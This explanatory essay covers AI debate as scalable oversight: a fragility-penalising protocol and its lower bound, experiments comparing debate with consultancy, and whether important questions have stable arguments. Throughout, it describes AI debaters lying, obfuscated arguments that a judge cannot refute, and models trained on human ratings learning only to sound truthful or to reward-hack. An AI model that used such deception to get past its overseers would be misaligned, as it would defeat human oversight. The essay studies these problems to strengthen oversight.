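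## Debate that penalises fragile arguments, and a proof of its limits

Prover-estimator debate stops a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, but she may still profit from a particular lie, and Bob needs a strategy tailored to hers. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of arguments. Bob now works out how easily errors in Alice's subclaims could overturn her conclusion, instead of estimating probabilities. If the argument is too fragile, he wins at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random to pursue. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

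### The rules

Their example is an AI agent that has carried out a research project in quantitative social science. Alice defends its claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The judge would accept this if most papers in the field were correct and supported it, so both debaters agree to use a majority rule. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true.
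2. She splits it into subclaims, one for each of 99 papers, of the form "this paper is correct and supports the assumption". She says which subclaims are true. If her answers don't lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how fragile her conclusion is, given those answers. If the result is above a limit that the designers chose beforehand, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the claim for the next round, and Alice has to stand by the answer she gave.
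5. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

Suppose only 49 of the 99 papers really support the assumption. Alice can lie about a single paper and report 50, but then one error would reverse her conclusion, so Bob objects and wins without checking any papers. She can avoid the objection by reporting a larger majority, but that takes more lies. If she reports 66, at least 17 of those reports are false, and Bob has a 26% chance of drawing one of them.

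Bob can't make the objection unfairly, because it depends only on the agreed rule and Alice's own answers. The judge can repeat the calculation.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob measures fragility by fractional block sensitivity, the same ρ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate. Informally, ρ is high when the errors that would overturn a conclusion can be spread thinly across its subclaims, which makes a lie easy to hide. A liar could choose at random which subclaims to get wrong, while always getting enough of them wrong to change the result. If the best she can do is keep each subclaim's chance of being wrong down to 1 in 50, ρ is 50.

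The exact definition is a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under conditions that are also sums. Take the agreed rule and Alice's answers. A sensitive block B is a set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if all of them flipped together. Give each sensitive block a weight w_B, and

maximise Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

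The maximum is ρ. If the liar picks block B with probability w_B/ρ, each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being wrong.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same best value. In this case the dual gives Bob his strategy. He assigns a weight tᵢ to each subclaim i, and has to

minimise Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The minimum is also ρ. Bob draws each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ, where tᵢ is its weight. Any set of errors that overturns the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, so he draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

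Three cases show how much ρ can vary:

- **Two thirds of the papers support the claim.** To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the papers would have to change sides, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. Bob draws evenly from the supporting papers and has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report, so ρ = 4. With exactly 66 papers out of 99, it is 66/17, or about 3.9.
- **50 of 99 papers support it.** Any one of the 50 can overturn the result. Bob has to give each of them a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.
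- **Every one of n steps must hold.** Any of the n steps can be the false one, so ρ = n.

The rule's effect also depends on the answers the debaters give. If Alice says that a chain of n steps fails because step 3 is false, she can be wrong about the chain only if she is wrong about step 3, so ρ is 1 and Bob always checks that step.

The weights are most useful when some evidence matters more than the rest. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that most real computations contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to spell out what a question means before presenting evidence, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs both a correct reading of the question and a two-thirds majority of papers. The reading gets a weight of 1 and the papers share a weight of about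 4, so ρ rises only to about 5, and Bob checks the reading about one time in five. If he drew evenly from all 100 subclaims, he would check it one time in a hundred. The method can therefore handle one indispensable premise, but each further one adds another 1 to ρ.

### Why the primality argument fails

Alice's argument that N is prime belongs to the third case. All ten of her claims about intervals have to be true, so ρ is 10. If the designers have set the limit at 4, Bob wins at once without having to look for the factor.

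Alice can get under the limit by splitting the range into two intervals each round, which gives a ρ of 2. But then she needs about 1,024 rounds instead of 308 to narrow the range to one number, and Bob's chance of following the factor through every round is still about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. The protocol blocks this by fixing the number of rounds. If Alice has only three rounds, she ends up with an enormous interval that no person can judge.

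The limit depends on an argument's structure, not on whether its conclusion is true. If N really were prime, an honest Alice who argued by intervals would lose in the same way. Writing out a primality test would not help her, because every step of the test has to be correct. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle such a test.

### How often a lie is caught

Li and colleagues proved that if Alice's first answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever she does. If her current answer is wrong but follows from her subclaims under a correct rule, at least one of her answers to the subclaims must also be wrong. Correcting all the wrong ones would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and Bob draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Unless she has already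 lost, she is still defending a false answer after d rounds with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and the person judging the last subclaim will then reject it.

If every claim splits into 99 subclaims and there are three rounds, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The table shows how many debates Bob needs for a 99% chance of catching a lie at least once.

| At every level, the conclusion rests on | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed |
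|---|---|---|---|
| two thirds of the subclaims being true | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 being true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| all 99 being true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the last row, checking every leaf once would take less work than running the debates. In the first row, 293 debates replace a search of almost a million leaves. Most of this saving comes from the protocol making Alice give a sturdy argument, which lets random checks work. Even if Bob ignored the linear program and drew evenly from all 99 subclaims, about 1,000 debates would be enough, because at least a sixth of Alice's answers at each level would have to be false.

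An honest Alice wins every debate if she can find a tree in which every split stays within the limit and she can answer every subclaim she puts forward. In three rounds she answers 297 subclaims, so she doesn't have to work through the whole tree. But if she gets one of the 66 supposedly true subclaims wrong in each final round, Bob will draw it 1.5% of the time and she will lose. That is almost as often as a careful liar, who may lose only 1.6% of the time. The protocol requires arguments that can survive errors, but it still penalises an honest debater for errors that don't affect the conclusion.

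### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee holds in the worst case, so every lie carries at least the stated risk, however rarely Alice lies. In the July revision of the earlier protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months later, four of them showed that it was unnecessary, at least for stable arguments.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning one that does best whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, whereas here Bob uses the same strategy against every Alice. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, so honesty is exactly dominant for her. For Bob it is only approximately dominant, and only if the debate is repeated enough times for him to catch a lie almost surely. In a single debate, if Bob happened to know which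 paper Alice had misreported, he would do better to pick it than to draw at random.

Li and colleagues expect training towards a dominant strategy to be much more stable and tractable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible, since Bob's side is a fixed calculation that a developer could program directly. But a single debate gives Alice little reason to stop lying, because in the first row of the table she could win 63 of every 64 debates in which she lies.

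The protocol also answers several questions on the UK AISI list, which dates from before the correction to the definition of stability. The prover no longer has to work out where the estimator's probabilities are furthest from the truth. The protocol states Bob's strategy explicitly, whereas the earlier proof showed only that a suitable Bob exists. Bob may still have a lot to calculate, because the linear program has one condition for every sensitive block. Ten subclaims have at most 1,023 blocks, but 99 could have around 10²⁹. There is a shortcut for majority votes, since only the number of true subclaims matters, but there may not be one for more complicated rules.

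In the 2018 game, Bob could answer an argument with a counterargument, but neither of the newer protocols allows this. UK AISI also asks whether researchers can bring counterarguments back without bringing back obfuscated arguments, and this question is still open.

### The lower bound

To see why Bob can't do much better, suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, and a checker has time to examine five. However the checker chooses them, at least one of the 50 papers has no more than a 10% chance of being examined. Compare a world where Alice's conclusion is true with one that is identical except that this paper is flawed, which makes her conclusion false. The checker can notice the difference only by examining that paper, so its chance of accepting the conclusion differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two worlds.

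Li and colleagues extended this argument to trees of any depth. If ρ is at least a given value at every split, a checker that asks m questions can shift its chance of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ between two worlds with opposite answers. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% error rate, the checker needs at least 63 questions. The protocol runs 293 debates that end in one question each, which is within a factor of five of this lower bound. The bound applies to each tree, not just the hardest tree with a given ρ, which is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal.

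The checker in the proof is deliberately strong. It consists of the judge and an honest Bob working together, sees the whole tree, and may question Alice as much as it likes. Its m questions include the ones Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say. The bound therefore limits how much computation the AI debaters can save, as well as how much human time. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound because, although the judge may ask only one question, Bob has to work through the whole argument to find the step worth asking about.

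The proof assumes that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 subclaims depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. Real arguments often rely on the same assumption in several places, so some may be easier to check than the bound suggests.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied how much a judge has to read, but not how much work it takes to search for a flaw. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

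A judge who reads b bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2ᵇ different positions. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random could lower this minimum by at most three bits.

Their method, in which the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, comes close to the minimum number of bits a judge must read. The judge reads the address of one logic gate, its output and its two inputs, which takes 23 bits for a million gates and only about 43 for a trillion.

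For the primality argument, this saves the judge a little reading, but the judge's part was already easy. It doesn't help Bob, who still can't choose the right intervals without factoring N. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who never face this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open problems that matter here: debaters with limited computing power, and judges whose workings the debaters can't see. Human judges are an example of the second, since Alice can't write out a person's judgement gate by gate as she can a computer program.

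### Beyond black-box judgement

Li and colleagues, like earlier theorists of debate, give their protocol only black-box access to human judgement. The protocol can ask a person questions and use the answers, but not any knowledge of how the person reaches them. It must therefore allow for any answer being different while all the others stay the same. The proof of the lower bound depends on this, because it changes a few answers and leaves the rest alone.

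The primality example shows how much knowing a problem's structure can help. If the answer for each interval could be anything, a checker would need on the order of 10³⁰⁸ questions to verify Alice's argument. But the answers are connected by laws of arithmetic, which a primality test uses to determine quickly whether the number is prime.

Complexity theorists have a general method of this kind. A single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a weak judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE if the judge can rewrite the computation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at relatively few points, so a lie about one of them will probably fail a check at a random point. Some of these points don't correspond to any real question, and a person can't say what their judgement would be there. Li and colleagues call it implausible that anyone could adapt the method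 to people, since that would require being able to "read the code" of human judgement. They still conclude that getting past the limit set by ρ requires relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way. They also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computing power, as in the earlier attempt to quiz a copy of her about products of known primes.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, try a more modest relaxation. They remove Bob because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. In one of their protocols, the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, and the judge needs to consult it only once. They show that a database can be put into this form and call the result a first step towards sources that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement has a comparable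 structure.

Their other protocols keep the black box but require a conclusion that stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers change. The judge can then check a sample of the answers, whose size grows roughly as 1/ε. Li and colleagues point out that when all the answers feed into one rule, such a conclusion has a ρ of at most about 1/ε, so this requirement is a special case of their own condition.

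Chen and colleagues think the requirement is reasonable because people make mistakes, and a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But their opening example is a legal contract, where every clause matters. If five people judge each of 200 clauses, three changed answers out of 1,000 can still reverse the verdict on the whole contract.

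Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Lean could check an honest proof that a number is prime, however fragile the argument. The contract fits neither category, because it is just as fragile but its clauses require human judgement.

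## The case for imperfect oversight that measurably helps

The theorists' guarantees are little use for a long contract, but people will want AI help with contracts anyway, and developers already train models on human ratings that contain mistakes. Experimental researchers at New York University (NYU), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore asked the more modest question of whether judges get more answers right when they hear a debate. If they do, debate could improve on current practice even if a clever enough liar could still beat it.

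Samuel Bowman, who worked at NYU and Anthropic, set out this position in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted people to be able to trust the answers they get from a model, even if some questions remain unanswered. In his version of debate, a judge who has not seen a fully satisfactory case for either side should stay at 50–50, even if one debater argued much better. He was content for many debates to end undecided, as long as judges were right when they did decide.

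A judge who follows this rule will reject some honest arguments along with the obfuscated ones, and Bowman accepted that. If the simplest argument for a correct answer is too complex for any human judge, he said, "we're stuck". If such questions turned out to be central to safety, researchers would have to return to the 2018 proposal and its unsolved theoretical problems.

He thought partial success would still be valuable. A model might suggest drug candidates for a new disease, but its suggestions are useless if nobody can tell whether to believe them. Many of the worst scenarios for AI also involve a system convincing people of something false, which becomes harder as people get better at finding out what the system believes.

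Julian Michael, who led NYU's experiments with human debaters, said in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the most encouraging result would be for judges to get better at finding the truth as debaters get better at winning. More capable systems would then make oversight stronger. He did not think this would solve alignment. Debate might establish whether a model did what someone asked, but people often ask for something other than what they want, and sometimes want things they would reject after more thought.

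### What debate has to beat

To test debate, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. In the usual design, called sandwiching, a non-expert uses an oversight method and the researchers measure how close she gets to an expert's accuracy. Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees only the short passages they quote from it.

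In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge asks questions. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model trains to earn higher ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use also resembles consultancy, because one model argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable person questions it.

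However, real chatbots are usually right more than half the time. A judge who always believed the AI would score 50% in consultancy but 90% with an assistant that was right nine times in ten. Researchers have therefore added comparisons with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help, and open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

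The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write one-turn and then two-turn debates about QuALITY stories for human judges. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues let debates run longer and recruited stronger debaters. Nineteen people took part between February and August 2023, including 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team. All served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software. Consultants got twice as much space, so that judges saw the same amount of text per round.

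Judges stated a probability for each answer and chose when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at 90% lost 0.15 points if right and 3.3 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalized overconfidence.

Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The two groups of sessions were not perfectly matched, because the researchers introduced consultancy only in June. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which the researchers expected better debaters to do less often. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

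Bowman called the 84% both reassuring and worrying. The students had come in for several hours a week over several months, and judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

Anthropic's 2023 progress update, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, replaced the people with models. Bowman described a setup in which two debaters based on Claude 2 each wrote one long argument about a QuALITY story, and another version of Claude 2 judged them. Training made the debaters more persuasive by about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to beat an untrained debater about 64% of the time. The judge also became more accurate during this training, though Bowman said its scores were "still not great".

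Akbir Khan and colleagues reported a stronger result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They prompted leading models to debate the same kind of question, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as Michael had hoped. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but Michael noted that the AI judge in that comparison sided with the consultant around 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They still found the positive trend for debate, but not for consultancy.

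Nearly all the evidence came from reading comprehension until *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but a judge that read the article did at least as well. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

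Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its answer. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced by correct and incorrect choices. Adding an opponent made them slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much less likely to accept a wrong one. This matters for training because, without an opponent, a model that is sincerely mistaken will earn rewards for its mistakes.

### Gaps in information and gaps in ability

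The 2024 results suggest that much of debate's early success came from showing judges text they couldn't otherwise see. An NYU judge who spent half an hour reading the story would have had the same information as the debaters. Bowman acknowledged that in a long enough debate about a story, the debaters would end up quoting all of it, and the judge could ignore their arguments and read the quotes.

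A gap in ability is different. The judge can see everything relevant and still can't work out the answer, like a layperson with a complete proof in front of her. This is the gap that scalable oversight ultimately has to bridge, and it is where obfuscated arguments arise. When Alice claims that N is prime, nobody is hiding a document from the judge or from Bob. In a debate about a 6,000-word story, by contrast, a debater who has read it can usually find the line that contradicts a lie. High accuracy in such debates is therefore very weak evidence about obfuscation. (Michael and colleagues do write that consultants caused many errors by "obfuscating" evidence, but they mean that the consultants kept relevant passages from the judge.)

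Information gaps still matter in practice. A manager who hasn't read a million-line codebase is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story, and debaters are useful if they can point her to the right ten lines. But this doesn't help if she can't tell whether those lines are correct.

Bowman's group had already seen the need for harder questions. It helped create GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics that scientists from other fields mostly get wrong, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Bowman hoped to run debates in which careful judges could spend hours on a question and still depend on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues later included GPQA among their nine tasks, but they used language models as judges.

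### People with beliefs of their own

Judges in the reading experiments had no prior opinions about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued the cases over three rounds, using scientific sources it could cite. Each judge gave an answer before and after the rounds.

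Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream beliefs, who ended 15 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Among sceptics the difference was about five points, which could easily be due to chance.

In the same data, debate's advantage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Judges were right in 84% of the consultancies where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more often, a single adviser with better than about 70% accuracy would leave them more accurate than debate did, and one with 90% accuracy would bring them to about 79%. Debate is therefore more attractive when the developer has no idea how often a model is right, or suspects that it is lying, than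 when the model is an ordinary, mostly reliable assistant.

The most recent large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

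| Study | What the debaters had and judges lacked | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

The 16-point improvement in the last row is the largest in the table among those measured from a judge's own starting point. But the debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so a nine-point difference in final accuracy could be luck. Judges who are right 58% of the time would also be poor supervisors, even if debate has improved their accuracy.

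Carro and colleagues' data also allow a rough test of Bowman's idea that judges should decide only when they are sure. Across all participants who had read a debate on the point in question, 61% of judgements were correct. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. The participants were members of the public reading one short debate, so trained judges might be better at knowing when they have seen enough.

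The AI judges' results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers planted no beliefs in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, most of the other leading models barely changed, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the larger models already knew most of the facts, and propose that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, even this experiment, in which nobody withheld a text from the judges, mainly measured the benefit of receiving new information.

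### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests ability more cleanly by giving the judge the whole problem. It used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

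The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judges who checked: consultancy | Judges who checked: debate |
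|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separate the groups: the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the criticism. A useful critic might give an input on which the program fails, which the judge can then trace through the code. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the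 judge, and judges often just summarised the criticism.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can help with more than missing text, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. It also suggests that scoring answers may not require a full debate, because one critique produced nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals changed almost nothing.

A reader of the accompanying forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, doubted that the gains showed better judgement. A judge who guesses at random gets an F1 score of 0.5 if it approves half the answers but only 0.18 if it approves nine in ten, so a critic could raise the score just by making the judge approve fewer answers. The paper gives a reasonable reply: in the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions but rejected right ones at almost the same rate. If the judges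 had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more right solutions too.

The same reader's other objection is harder to answer. The critic could agree with the proposer, and neither had to defend a falsehood, so the set-up was more like a well-organised grader than an adversarial debate. The researchers accepted this description, but said they chose the design because forcing a consultant to argue for answers it thinks are wrong makes consultancy look worse than it is. Even so, the test included no determined liar, so it can't show how debate copes with one.

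Two other experiments varied how capable the participants were. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), debaters argued about questions designed to catch common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* used the 2018 game again, in which agents reveal parts of an image. As the agents became more capable, consultancy misled a fixed judge more, whereas debate's accuracy stayed level. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's guesses from randomly chosen parts of the image, so the opponent kept the judge from being misled but added little information.

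### Whether these experiments could detect obfuscation

In 2025, Barnes and Irving each argued that the experiments since 2020 could not settle whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. Irving thought the experiments were too underpowered, in several ways, to detect the problem. Barnes argued that a study looking for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline needs many cases, so each case has to be short, and a judge who spends ten minutes on a question is unlikely to get deep enough into an argument to encounter the problem.

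The required sample sizes support her point. A study needs about 250 sessions of each kind, or 500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that between 84% and 74%. Rahman and colleagues managed 896 sessions because each took an average of 11 minutes. If judges spent an hour on each session, as some did in the OpenAI experiments of 2019, 500 sessions would take 500 hours of judging alone.

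Barnes would rather test whether informed, well-trained judges who work through each question thoroughly get the right answer very reliably. This needs far fewer cases. If judges were right on 29 independent questions in a row, researchers could be 95% confident that the judges' accuracy was above 90%. A failure would be useful too, because the researchers could read the transcript and see how the liar won. Her group at OpenAI had worked this way with a 90% target, which none of the human results in the table above reaches.

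Irving agreed about the high standard and also wanted more experiments with people. He emphasized building question sets likely to produce obfuscated arguments, since an ordinary benchmark may contain few. One suggestion in the same discussion was to ask whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different but valid proof. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

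Good questions are hard to find even for simpler experiments. In a longer version of their post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky's group reported abandoning several benchmarks because too many of the official answers were wrong, and others because the models could already answer nearly every question. Questions for Irving's purpose would need both reliable answers and tempting false arguments that experts can't easily refute.

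The criticism applies unevenly. Michael and colleagues' judges had months of practice and feedback and could continue a debate for as long as they thought worthwhile, so the study was not shallow, but it used questions whose answers were in a story. Elasky and colleagues used problems that are hard for the judge, but a single failing input can refute a wrong program. Their two conditions also failed together in both unsuccessful pairings. With an obfuscated argument, one condition would hold and the other would fail, because Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is wrong, so he is a better classifier than the judge, but he has no particular step for the judge to check.

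These measurements also depend on how strongly the models are pushed to mislead. Most of the AI debaters were following a prompt, but a model trained against a judge has many thousands of chances to find what that judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) set out to study this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

Michael and colleagues expect accuracy to rise as debaters improve, because better honest debaters will miss less evidence. Barnes and Christiano's result gives a reason to expect accuracy to fall on some questions, since a more skilful liar can build arguments that no equally skilled honest debater can refute. Khan and colleagues found an upward trend, but in debates about stories, where debaters can always quote the evidence. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker upward trend across a wider range of tasks, but the 2024 models they used may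 not have been able to build a good obfuscated argument.

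## Do the questions that matter have robust arguments?

Prover-estimator debate and the later protocol of Li and colleagues both reject a correct argument if a small error could easily reverse its conclusion. How useful they are depends on how often true and important claims have stable arguments. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in 2025, they said their work did not resolve whether most questions have such arguments in practice.

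### Barnes's two hopes

In a reply underneath the announcement, Barnes said the mathematics impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition-based methods. She called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading" and expected it to change. The July 2026 revision kept the title, though the claim in its abstract is only to mitigate the problem.

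Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes whether she was unmoved because she had known all along that the problem was only one of completeness, or because she thought Bob's winning strategy took too much computation to matter. In the first case, he suggested, the result should still be news to most people who had heard of the problem. Her answer was closer to the first, and she and Christiano had already written in 2020 that a judge can trust a conclusion that would survive a few errors. The new theorems define this class of arguments exactly and give a procedure for judging them, which nobody had in 2020. They don't establish how many true claims have such arguments, so Barnes's reaction is fair about the size of the problem but slightly harsh about the progress.

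One of Barnes's two broad reasons for hope was that obfuscation may rarely come up in practice. She thought it plausible that her method for building an obfuscated argument for any proposition fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. For most things the debaters know, the honest side may also have an argument compact and stable enough to win with. She wrote that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may simply have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In the debate about the two pipes, for instance, a measurement of real jets would have supported the honest answer without depending on the argument about perpetual motion.

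Barnes also found counterexamples easy to find. Christiano's example is unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated sentences to compare. The model may be right about what a word means, but its evidence is a faint pattern across a huge number of sentences, and no handful of them would persuade a judge. Barnes allowed that such cases might be relatively rare.

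Her other hope is a protocol that can distinguish two kinds of unstable argument. In the first kind, the argument follows the debaters' own understanding of the subject, so they could quickly find the branch with a flaw if there were one. A proof that a primality test works is of this kind, because mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly decide whether a proposed lemma is correct. In the second kind, such as Alice's argument about intervals and factors, the debaters would have no idea where to look. The newer protocols treat both kinds alike because they are based only on how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. A protocol that could distinguish them would let a judge trust some long, unstable arguments. It still wouldn't give the judge access to knowledge that a model can't support with an argument people can understand.

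Li and colleagues reached much the same open question through theory. They ask whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Pfau instead emphasised that, from his experience with current models, he strongly expected language models to keep generalising usefully from tasks with checkable answers to questions whose answers are harder to check. If they do, debate only has to make that generalisation more reliable, and its practical value depends on how much the extra training costs. He still considered it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist.

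### Proofs, surveys and code

Long proofs do worst. A proof of 1,024 steps has a ρ of 1,024 if Alice presents it all at once. She can instead claim that the first half and the second half are both correct, then split a half in the same way, and so on. Each split has a ρ of 2, but she needs ten splits to reach a single step, and their ρ values multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a false step is therefore no better than if he had picked a step at random.

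Li and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that people should be very suspicious of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence and also relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step. This is persuasive for a contract, because a person who judges each of 200 clauses correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, has about a 13% chance of getting all of them right. It is much less persuasive for a mathematical proof, where the steps aren't fuzzy and a computer can often check them.

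Surveys of evidence do better, but only when the evidence leans clearly one way. Suppose a share s of the papers supports a claim and a majority decides. A share s − ½ of all the papers would have to change sides to reverse the result, so

ρ = s / (s − ½).

The number of papers hardly affects ρ, which is 2.25 with 90% support, 6 with 60% and 11 with 55%. If an argument has three levels of such surveys, ρᵈ rises from about 11 at 90% support to 1,331 at 55%. This is awkward, because people are most likely to want help with questions that divide experts. The judge also has to accept that a majority should decide, and might reasonably refuse in a field whose journals seldom publish negative results.

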